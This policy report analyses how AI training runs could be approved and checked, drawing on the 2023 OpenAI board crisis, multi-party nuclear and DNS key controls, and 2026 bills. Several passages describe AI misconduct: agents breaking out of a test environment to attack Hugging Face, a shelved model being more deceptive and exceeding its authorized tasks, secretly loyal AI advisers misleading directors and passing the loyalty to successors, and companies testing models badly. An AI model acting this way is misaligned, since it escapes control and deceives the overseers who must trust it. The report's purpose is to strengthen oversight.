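The old directors still had their legal powers. They could have refused to resign and kept Altman out, but the company would have had hardly any staff left. Staff can restrain a leader by threatening to resign, but here the threat restored a leader whom the board had removed.

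### A failed check or a bad decision?

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the bleaker interpretation at the time: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." OpenAI had told the public that its board could overrule everyone with money at stake, but the board failed the first time it used its strongest power, firing the CEO, against the wishes of staff and investors.

Others blame the directors. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. According to the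 summary, the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

WilmerHale's client was a committee of the new board. That board had an interest in closing the matter, and it restored Altman's seat when it announced WilmerHale's findings. But WilmerHale also found that the old board had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, which did not help Altman's case. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman removed, agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

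The directors' hardest problem was that fairness required telling Altman about the accusations, but Sutskever believed that telling him would end the process. The board could have suspended Altman, announced an outside investigation and kept Murati in charge until it ended. The staff might still have revolted, but they would have been objecting to an investigation rather than an unexplained firing.

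The evidence suggests that a better-prepared board might have won, but also that a board that needs employees' support to remove a chief executive can't protect the public from a popular one. The power to halt one training run might be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because employees could accept a delay without fearing for the company's survival.

### The GPT-4 test in India

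An earlier dispute concerned the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review AI systems before release. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had bypassed this board in 2022 by quietly testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

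Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that GPT-4 ran in India before the safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The article calls the test one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that Altman did not share what he knew about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

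WilmerHale found that product safety concerns did not cause the dismissal, but a failure to tell the board about a skipped review could still have contributed to it. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over such an omission whether or not they think the product was dangerous.

If the reports are right, the joint board failed because Microsoft could release GPT-4 without the board's permission. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI shared its most capable models' weights with nobody except Microsoft, so Microsoft had everything it needed to run the model. Approval is much harder to bypass if the approver, or someone who answers to it, controls something the applicant needs to proceed.

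Murati described what appears to be a separate incident. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need review by the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo in his memo, but he admitted under oath that he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed that model.

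David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board can't accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. The principle is sound regardless of who paid him, because nobody could know beforehand that the model would be safe.

### The safety committee and the attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University (The Decoder). Altman left the committee that year.

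In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority to review the change and attached conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
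- It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change in the committee's authority.

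The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also requires that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board.

If OpenAI now weakened the committee, the California attorney general could go to court in San Francisco, whereas the old board had no comparable outsider to support it. Employees and members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so they would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

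The restructuring also reduced the nonprofit's power. According to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, the nonprofit previously had management-level control of the whole business. It now has that control only over safety and security, though it also has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and shares the right to remove them.

The committee has explicit power to halt a model's release. Its wider approval right may also cover training, since the committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment." But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right, so outsiders can't tell whether the company needs the committee's permission to start a training run.

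In an interview published by Fortune (2025) that November, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release. In May 2026 he testified that it had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. The committee therefore uses its power, but nobody outside knows why it wanted the delays or how long they lasted.

The coalition's September review, Not For Private Gain (2026), found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but the committee's four members are part-time directors who must rely largely on people working for the company they oversee. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had also not yet appointed the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

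In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, before the attack, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. The models were unreleased, so a committee that heard only about proposed releases would have had no decision to make about them.

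### Stopping a run and shelving a model

That summer, OpenAI paused part of its training and testing when a model called Astra approached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety framework. It restarted its largest run on August 28. The coalition objects that OpenAI had not yet added safeguards for critical models to the framework, as it was supposed to. OpenAI did not need outside approval for either the pause or the restart.

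The best example of a company stopping its own release came a month later, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

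OpenAI gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 in a competitive market, so its standards had some force. But the company's leaders announced this decision as their own, soon after the Hugging Face attack had made a risky launch more embarrassing, whereas the directors in 2023 were acting against the chief executive. The decision is therefore evidence that OpenAI can restrain itself, but not that anyone could restrain its leaders if they wanted to go ahead. It also concerned the model's release, not its training.

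### Ways an insider could take control

Insider seizure means that someone within a company or approving body gains practical control of its decisions without having the right to it. The OpenAI crisis suggests how a determined insider could do this without breaking into anything, though it is not a clear case of seizure, because the directors agreed to the deal that ended the crisis.

The most direct way for an insider to control approval is to choose the approvers. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board. McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director about McCauley's view on removing Toner. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the six directors would probably have split three to three on dismissing Altman. The safety committee is now part of a board on which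 Altman sits. Fixed terms and having separate bodies fill different seats would help prevent any executive from gaining a majority by waiting for vacancies.

Directors' experience matters as much as their loyalty. Campbell worried that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked their predecessors' background in safety. The two who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such appointments can make a board less able to challenge an executive even if nobody planned it, though they don't prove that any director will favor Altman.

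An insider can control approval by leaving honest approvers in place and controlling what they are told. A favorable summary the evening before a vote may be enough. An approver needs the right to question any employee without a manager present, and employees need a way to reach the approver directly. The California agreement gives Kolter the documents that company directors receive, but that doesn't help if nobody has told those directors about a problem.

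Whoever decides what counts as a new model can also decide what needs approval. A company might call a successor model an update, or a large training run an experiment. Honest people will disagree about some cases, since model families and repeated rounds of training blur the boundaries. The approver should therefore make the classification, and any employee should be able to ask it for a ruling before work begins.

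Finally, an insider can claim that there is no time to ask for approval because a competitor may be about to pull ahead, or because the company may face an attack that only a stronger model can stop. Such claims are sometimes true. But even if research output doubles every two months, a lab that waits two days for a meeting falls only about 2 percent behind an equal rival. Emergency rules can also make it easier to stop a run than to start one. One official could be allowed to halt a run immediately, with a full review soon afterward, but nobody could start one alone. The stricter rule for starting is justified because a mistaken start may produce something that nobody can take back, which is worse than the time and money wasted by a mistaken halt.

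### Secret loyalties

All of these methods require other people to cooperate or remain unaware. AI systems secretly loyal to an insider could reduce the number of people that insider needs to deceive. Forethought treats such systems mostly as a means of seizing a state, but they would also be useful for controlling an approver.

Suppose a company's directors use an AI adviser to summarize safety reports that are too long for them to read. If the adviser secretly serves the chief executive, it could describe a serious warning as minor, and the directors would vote without realizing there was anything to discuss. This could happen even if every director were independent and well-intentioned, and replacing them would not help if their successors used the same adviser.

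The danger grows when AI systems help build and review their successors. A system with a secret loyalty could help pass that loyalty on to its successor and then recommend the successor for approval. The successor would then review the system after it. As AI takes over more of this work, fewer people are in a position to notice the loyalty.

A simple calculation shows why it matters who does the reviewing. Suppose reviewers have a 20 percent chance of discovering a hidden loyalty in each generation, and a company trains six generations a year. The loyalty then has a 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, chance of surviving the year undiscovered. If compromised systems take over more of the reviewing, so that the chance of discovery halves with each generation, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on, the loyalty's chance of surviving the year rises to 65 percent. Reviewers will almost certainly discover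 the loyalty eventually if their chance stays constant, but if it keeps halving, they probably never will, however many generations they review. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

An executive probably could not do this easily. While people still do the most important parts of training, several of them would probably have to help or ignore it, and any of them could report it. The executive would also have trouble confirming that the loyalty survived later training, since testing for it risks exposing it. These obstacles weaken as companies automate more of their research, so an approver would be wise to set up its defenses while many people still understand how a model was made.

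One defense is to have another developer's AI review each new model. That reviewer is less likely to share a loyalty planted inside the company, although it may know less about the company's methods. The approver should also know how its own AI advisers were trained and who can change their instructions, and it should keep enough records to reopen old decisions. If investigators find a loyalty in one generation of models, they can no longer trust any approval that generation took part in, including approvals of the systems now in use.

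### The Oversight Committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicts an approval committee facing this problem. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its research. Its newest system, Agent-4, seems to be working against its makers, and a whistleblower reveals the evidence. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest, much as OpenAI's board did.

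The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is worrying but inconclusive, and China is only months behind. In one ending, the committee lets the work continue. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The committee still has the authority to stop Agent-5, but its members come to rely on the system they are supposed to judge.

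In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers build systems that people can control. This creates a political problem, because any committee member could try to have a secret loyalty put into the new systems. The chief executive and the president both consider doing this. Each takes precautions against the other, and they agree to leave the committee in charge. They also make the committee's use of the AI more transparent, so that no member can easily use it for private ends.

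The scenario is fiction and can't establish how likely either ending is, but it separates two dangers that call for different protections. Better evidence about Agent-4 might have saved the first committee, whose members could all have been honest and still failed. The second committee understands its AI well enough, but it stays honest mainly because two powerful people distrust each other. If the president and the chief executive had been allies, or one had chosen the other, the remaining members would have needed a way to block an instruction that the two wanted to give.

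## Two-person rules and shared keys

In one ending of "AI 2027," a committee stays honest because the president and a chief executive distrust each other. Multi-party authorization can offer similar protection without depending on a personal rivalry. It allows an action only if a set number of separate people or bodies agree. The US military uses it to guard nuclear weapons, and a group of independent security experts uses it to guard a cryptographic key that protects the internet's address system.

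### Two people at every weapon

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the two-person rule for American nuclear weapons, which requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Both must have passed a background investigation and a medical screening, and both must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized act. In missile launch centers, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a website about nuclear command.

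Two people can still conspire, so many weapons also have coded locks. These locks, called permissive action links, block arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, dates them to the 1960s. The crews of missiles, submarines and bombers also need a code from outside, which arrives with the president's order. Until 1997, some submarine crews still had the technical ability to launch without an outside code if they lost contact with their commanders, according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*.

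Modern warheads also contain a safety switch that opens only when it receives a unique signal of human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

Insiders call the aim of these controls the "always/never" rule, which means that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) likewise requires protection against both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use." Requiring another person's agreement reduces the first risk and usually increases the second.

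### One person gives the order

Two-person rules and shared keys bind the people who handle and fire U.S. nuclear weapons, but not the president, who alone can order their use and needs nobody's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The president proves his identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit," but the code doesn't verify that his order is sensible. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

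The voting system for land-based missiles also makes refusal difficult. Five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. This prevents one rogue crew from starting a war, but it also means the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused.

Dumbacher writes that Harry Truman established the president's sole authority at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* found that later presidents were mostly horrified by the nuclear war plans they inherited and tried to avoid using the weapons. Their restraint is reassuring, but it depends on the character of whoever holds office, and Pettit thought people should not have to rely on that.

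Several proposals would add a second approver when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first. One bill would require approval from Congress, and another would require the defense secretary to certify that the order is valid and legal. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman want certifications from the defense secretary and the attorney general, except when an enemy is attacking. Participants in a discussion at CSIS, a think tank, also considered giving congressional leaders a say.

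Knight-Boyle doubts that a second approver would work. The defense secretary would be a weak check because the president appoints the secretary. Giving an unelected official a veto might also be unconstitutional. In a crisis, the second person could be dead or out of reach, or the two could disagree, leaving the country unable to respond. Knight-Boyle somewhat reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist.

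The strongest of these objections depends on the need for a quick decision. Analysts estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. But a company plans a large training run well ahead, so finding a second approver would rarely cause a dangerous delay. The objection about appointment applies just as much to AI, because a second signature adds little if a president or chief executive chooses both approvers.

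### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the address it receives. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that these signatures form a chain. The root key signing key is at the top of the chain. It signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the address system. Someone who broke this chain could send people to malicious sites without their noticing.

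ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, controls the top key through its IANA function. The company Verisign controls the second key. About four times a year, the two organizations and a group of outsiders hold a ceremony to sign the keys that Verisign will use in the coming quarter:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the keys it wants signed and sends it to IANA, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
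2. ICANN and Verisign staff, outside experts and external auditors meet in a secure facility.
3. At least three of seven outside experts, called crypto officers, use their credentials to unlock the device that contains the top key.
4. Staff follow a written script to sign the file, while the officers stay in the room for as long as the device is active.
5. IANA publishes the record.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate that runs the key, or Verisign. The policy discloses the PIN for the officers' smartcards, which is always 11223344. Security depends on separate people controlling the cards and on having witnesses.

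The public can check much of what happens at the key signing ceremonies. For the ceremony of February 11, 2026, in El Segundo, California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script with notes on what happened, the computer logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 numbered ceremonies from June 2010 to April 2026 and shows that officers were frequently replaced.

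The crypto officers have a much easier job than an approver of AI training would have. They need to check that the right file goes into the right machine, which a careful observer can do by following the script. An approver would have to judge whether a model that doesn't exist yet will be safe, which can't be determined by following a script. A ceremony could show that approvers voted freely on the correct documents, but they would still need enough knowledge to evaluate the contents.

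### Splitting a secret

IANA also keeps encrypted backups of the top key so that it can recover if its equipment is destroyed or fails. The master key that protects these backups is split into seven shares held by outsiders, and any five can restore it. No person or organization may ever have the whole master key, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

Splitting a key in this way is called secret sharing. Cutting a password into pieces would be a poor method, because each piece would reveal part of the password and losing one would ruin the rest. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Choose a random number, say 3, and add it repeatedly to the secret:

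| | Value |
|---|---|
| Secret | 5 |
| Ana's share (one step) | 8 |
| Ben's share (two steps) | 11 |
| Chloe's share (three steps) | 14 |

Ana and Chloe can find the secret by comparing their shares. The values rise by 6 over two steps, so each step is 3, and one step back from Ana's 8 gives the secret, 5. Ana can't work it out alone because she doesn't know the size of the step. The shares are points on a straight line, and two points determine a line. To require five people, the method uses a more complicated curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems also use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that four shares reveal nothing about the secret.

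Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. Once five people have rebuilt the key, anyone who copies it can use it without them. IANA therefore requires people to handle its keys inside secure devices and facilities.

In 2008 the US government considered going further and having several organizations operate the root key together. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* describes this option, in which each organization would have held a fragment of the key. For AI, dividing control among organizations would make more sense than dividing it among individuals, because a single employer can pressure all its staff at once.

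### How many approvals are enough

The protection from a shared decision can be calculated if the approvers are independent. Suppose each of *n* approvers has a probability *p* of being under someone's improper control, and a training run needs *k* approvals. If the honest approvers would all refuse a dangerous run, the chance that it gets approved anyway is:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

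C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Take three approvals out of five, with a 10 percent chance that each approver is compromised. There are ten ways for exactly three to be compromised, five ways for four, and one way for all five:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9 percent

A compromised approver might instead want to block a safe run, perhaps to help a competitor. Under a two-of-two rule, either person can do that alone, so the chance of a block is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Under a three-of-five rule, blocking takes three people, and the chance is again about 0.9 percent.

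The table's last column adds a 5 percent chance that one person or group controls all the approvers. The probability of wrongful approval under a three-of-five rule is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8 percent.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval with a 5% chance of joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% | – |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% | 6.0% |
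| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that independent appointment matters more than the number of signatures. With a 5 percent chance of joint control, requiring all five signatures instead of three barely reduces the chance of wrongful approval and makes wrongful refusal very likely. Keeping the three-of-five rule and cutting the chance of joint control to 1 percent would reduce wrongful approval from 5.8 percent to 1.8 percent.

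Joint control can fail without a conspiracy. Honest approvers can all make the same mistake if they rely on one company summary or one AI adviser, so they need to use separate sources of evidence as well as be appointed separately.

### What AI developers require

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party rule for access to model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, explain the reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. That permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says the rule is one of more than 100 security controls. Other developers may have similar rules that they keep private for security reasons.

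Anthropic designed this level of security mainly against outside thieves and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders," which includes anyone who can request temporary access to those systems. Anthropic therefore promised no strong protection against the employees whose requests the second person must approve. In May 2025, it was also still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

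The company also required extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and used Claude to help review routine changes. An AI reviewer may be checking code that a copy of itself wrote, and two copies of one model shouldn't count as two parties.

Anthropic's rule resembles the controls on nuclear launch crews. It limits what individual employees can do with an existing model, but does not give anyone a vote on whether to train the next one. An engineer who approves a colleague's access to weights for a project the chief executive ordered is in much the same position as an officer who turns the second launch key.

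### Who should vote on a successor model

The company already has a veto, because it decides whether to request approval. If it also had one of five votes under a three-of-five rule, it would need to persuade only two outsiders. It would be better for the company to submit the request, as Verisign does for the root key, and leave the voting to others.

A regulator has legal powers and permanent staff, so it could naturally hold one vote. But officials whom the same president can dismiss should share a single vote, however many departments they represent. Outside experts could hold other votes, provided they own no shares in AI companies and don't depend on those companies for work.

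Courts are more useful for hearing appeals than for voting on training runs. The Calvert Cliffs case showed that judges can enforce a clear procedure even when they can't assess the technology. A judge who had voted for a training run also couldn't fairly hear a challenge to it.

Legislators are too slow and too busy to vote on every run, but they could help choose the people who do. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the Constitution bars congressional leaders from appointing officials who enforce federal law. Congress could instead require Senate confirmation and staggered terms, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission. Even then, if one of five five-year terms ended each year, a president would have chosen a majority by the third year in office. Limiting how many members can come from one party would help, as would making the president choose from lists drawn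 up by independent bodies.

Another option is to require approval from two bodies chosen in different ways, such as a regulator and three of five outside experts. With the earlier 10 percent error rate and fully independent errors, the chance of wrongful approval would fall below 0.1 percent, but the chance of wrongful refusal would rise to about 11 percent. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for the few runs most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement, but not for routine training.

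### What the votes would authorize

The policy lets IANA's officers unlock the root key only to sign one kind of record or to prove that IANA has the key. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days.

A training permit could be similarly narrow. It would specify the starting model, the maximum computing power, the work AI systems may do unsupervised, and the tests required during training. It would also cover later rounds of post-training and have an expiry date. Requiring another vote before the company could exceed any of these limits would prevent the kind of unnoticed change that made the 737 MAX's software more dangerous during development.

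The approvers would also need proof of which plan they had approved. They could publish the plan's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, without revealing the plan's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so if a dispute arose later, an auditor could recalculate the hash and see whether the company had altered the plan.

It is also sensible to approve a plan for reversing a change before making it. IANA was replacing the root key at the time of the February 2026 ceremony, so staff produced signatures for continuing the replacement and others for reversing it. LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, written by a cryptographic officer, describes similar preparations in April 2025 for withdrawing the new key in an emergency. A training permit could likewise specify which test results would end the run and who would then control the unfinished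 model.

None of this would matter if the company could train without a permit. OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the decision last. Software in a data center could block any large job that lacked a valid permit, much as a coded lock prevents a weapon from being used. But a company that owns the data center could replace the software, so the lock would restrain its employees better than its leaders. A lock controlled by a separate cloud provider would be harder to remove, although many providers invest in AI companies or develop AI themselves.

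AI systems should not have access to the approvers' signing credentials, because a system that had them would not need anyone else's permission. The designers of nuclear weapons kept the signal of human intent out of the weapon for a similar reason.

### Emergencies

The Air Force's two-person rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises don't qualify, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. A rule letting one official halt a training run in an emergency could be equally narrow. Restarting the run should require the full number of votes or a decision by a separate body, such as the outside panel that could lift a halt under one proposal.

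The history of nuclear weapons shows why emergency permission to start something is dangerous. In April 1956 President Eisenhower gave air defense forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 he had extended it, allowing certain commanders to respond to major attacks if they had no time or no way to reach him. McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in 1961 that a subordinate could start a "thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative."

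Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic, full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Knight-Boyle finds that better warning and communications helped presidents gradually withdraw these advance permissions, and that the last formal one apparently ended in 1992.

IANA handled its own emergency more carefully. On April 7, 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it changed its policy to allow signing further ahead than usual. The ceremony on April 23 covered three quarters instead of one, and the next was in February 2021. Under the current policy, IANA must keep the extra signatures locked away until they are due, and Verisign and executives at both organizations must agree to any signing ahead.

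Similarly, AI approvers who expected to be unavailable could vote early on the next limited stage of a run and leave the permit with a second body, which would release it only if the company passed the agreed tests. Substitute approvers and secure communications would make this arrangement unnecessary in most cases.

### Deadlock, rubber stamps and collusion

A three-of-five rule makes deadlock less likely than a two-of-two rule, but this advantage depends on keeping the seats full. With two seats empty, all three remaining approvers must agree, and the chance of wrongful refusal in the earlier example rises from 0.9 percent to 27 percent. A president could paralyze the system by not nominating anyone. Letting members stay until their successors take office, or naming substitutes in advance, would prevent this. Some deadlocks are useful, however. If well-informed approvers can't agree that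 a run is safe, the company probably needs to produce better evidence.

Approvers who sign whatever they receive do even more damage than empty seats. If two of five always say yes, a dangerous run needs only one vote from the other three. The chance of wrongful approval is then 27 percent, nearly three times as high as with a single careful approver. Group decisions can also make people careless, since each may assume that someone else has read the documents. Requiring written reasons from every approver would make this carelessness harder to hide. An auditor could also submit mock applications containing a serious flaw and record who noticed it.

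Collusion is harder to detect, because approvers who trade favors can still write good reasons for their decisions. A company might also offer several of them jobs after their terms end. Banning such jobs for some years would help. Publishing each person's votes would also help, because outsiders could look for approvers who always side with the same company. Secret votes would protect approvers from retaliation but make favoritism much harder to find. A reasonable compromise would be to give each vote to an independent auditor immediately and publish it after a short delay.

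## The 2026 bills in Congress to license or block AI models

After the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market by letter in June, members of Congress drafted bills that would let the government stop a dangerous AI model under known rules. None has passed. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will probably start from these drafts.

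### Four bills compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of these bills with a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test it.

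The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

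Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan wrote an earlier version with Republican Jay Obernolte, which went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that version as "a visibility bill at heart," built on transparency, audits and incident reports, plus an emergency power. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

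The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers only emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary could issue an order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

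| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER | Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Government evaluators | Independent organizations | No testing before release |
| What the government can stop | Any release it has not approved | Dangerous releases, and growth beyond set limits | Dangerous models | Models involved in a serious incident |
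| If the government does nothing | The model stays unreleased | Release goes ahead once testing is done | Release goes ahead | The model keeps running |

The last row follows from how each power works. Under a licensing law, a regulator can hold up a company by not answering. Under the other bills, officials have to act, although SAFE's evaluators could cause the same delay by testing slowly. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a deadline for a decision under any of the three Commerce bills or describe what a developer would have to prove to get a license under MONITOR, though both details would matter more to a company than which agency regulates it.

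As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the four bills requires permission to start a training run. The Kill Switch Act may not cover a model still in testing, because its orders apply when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The bill would cover a repeat of that attack only if "deployed" includes internal use. The cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

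The bill's fines are large for a small developer. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum fine for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue, about $1.4 million, of a company at the bill's threshold of $500 million a year. A company with a hundred times that revenue could afford to pay the fine while it contested the order.

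In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain releases, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Elsewhere in the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. None of these three proposals had a date for a vote.

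### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government the power to approve successor models. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing the models. CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

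A limit on capabilities would cap how much a company's models could improve each year. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If CAISI held Anthropic to the earlier pace and Anthropic's researchers continued at the new one, they would reach the year's limit in about 6.3 months (12 ÷ 1.9). The company would then have to hold back its next model or slow its development.

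A company could break the limit by accident because a new model's abilities are hard to predict, so the law would have to specify whether the company must then delete the model, lock it away or merely wait. A company near its limit would also have a reason to test its models badly, since low scores would leave it more room under the limit. SAFE's resident evaluators would be valuable because they could run the tests themselves.

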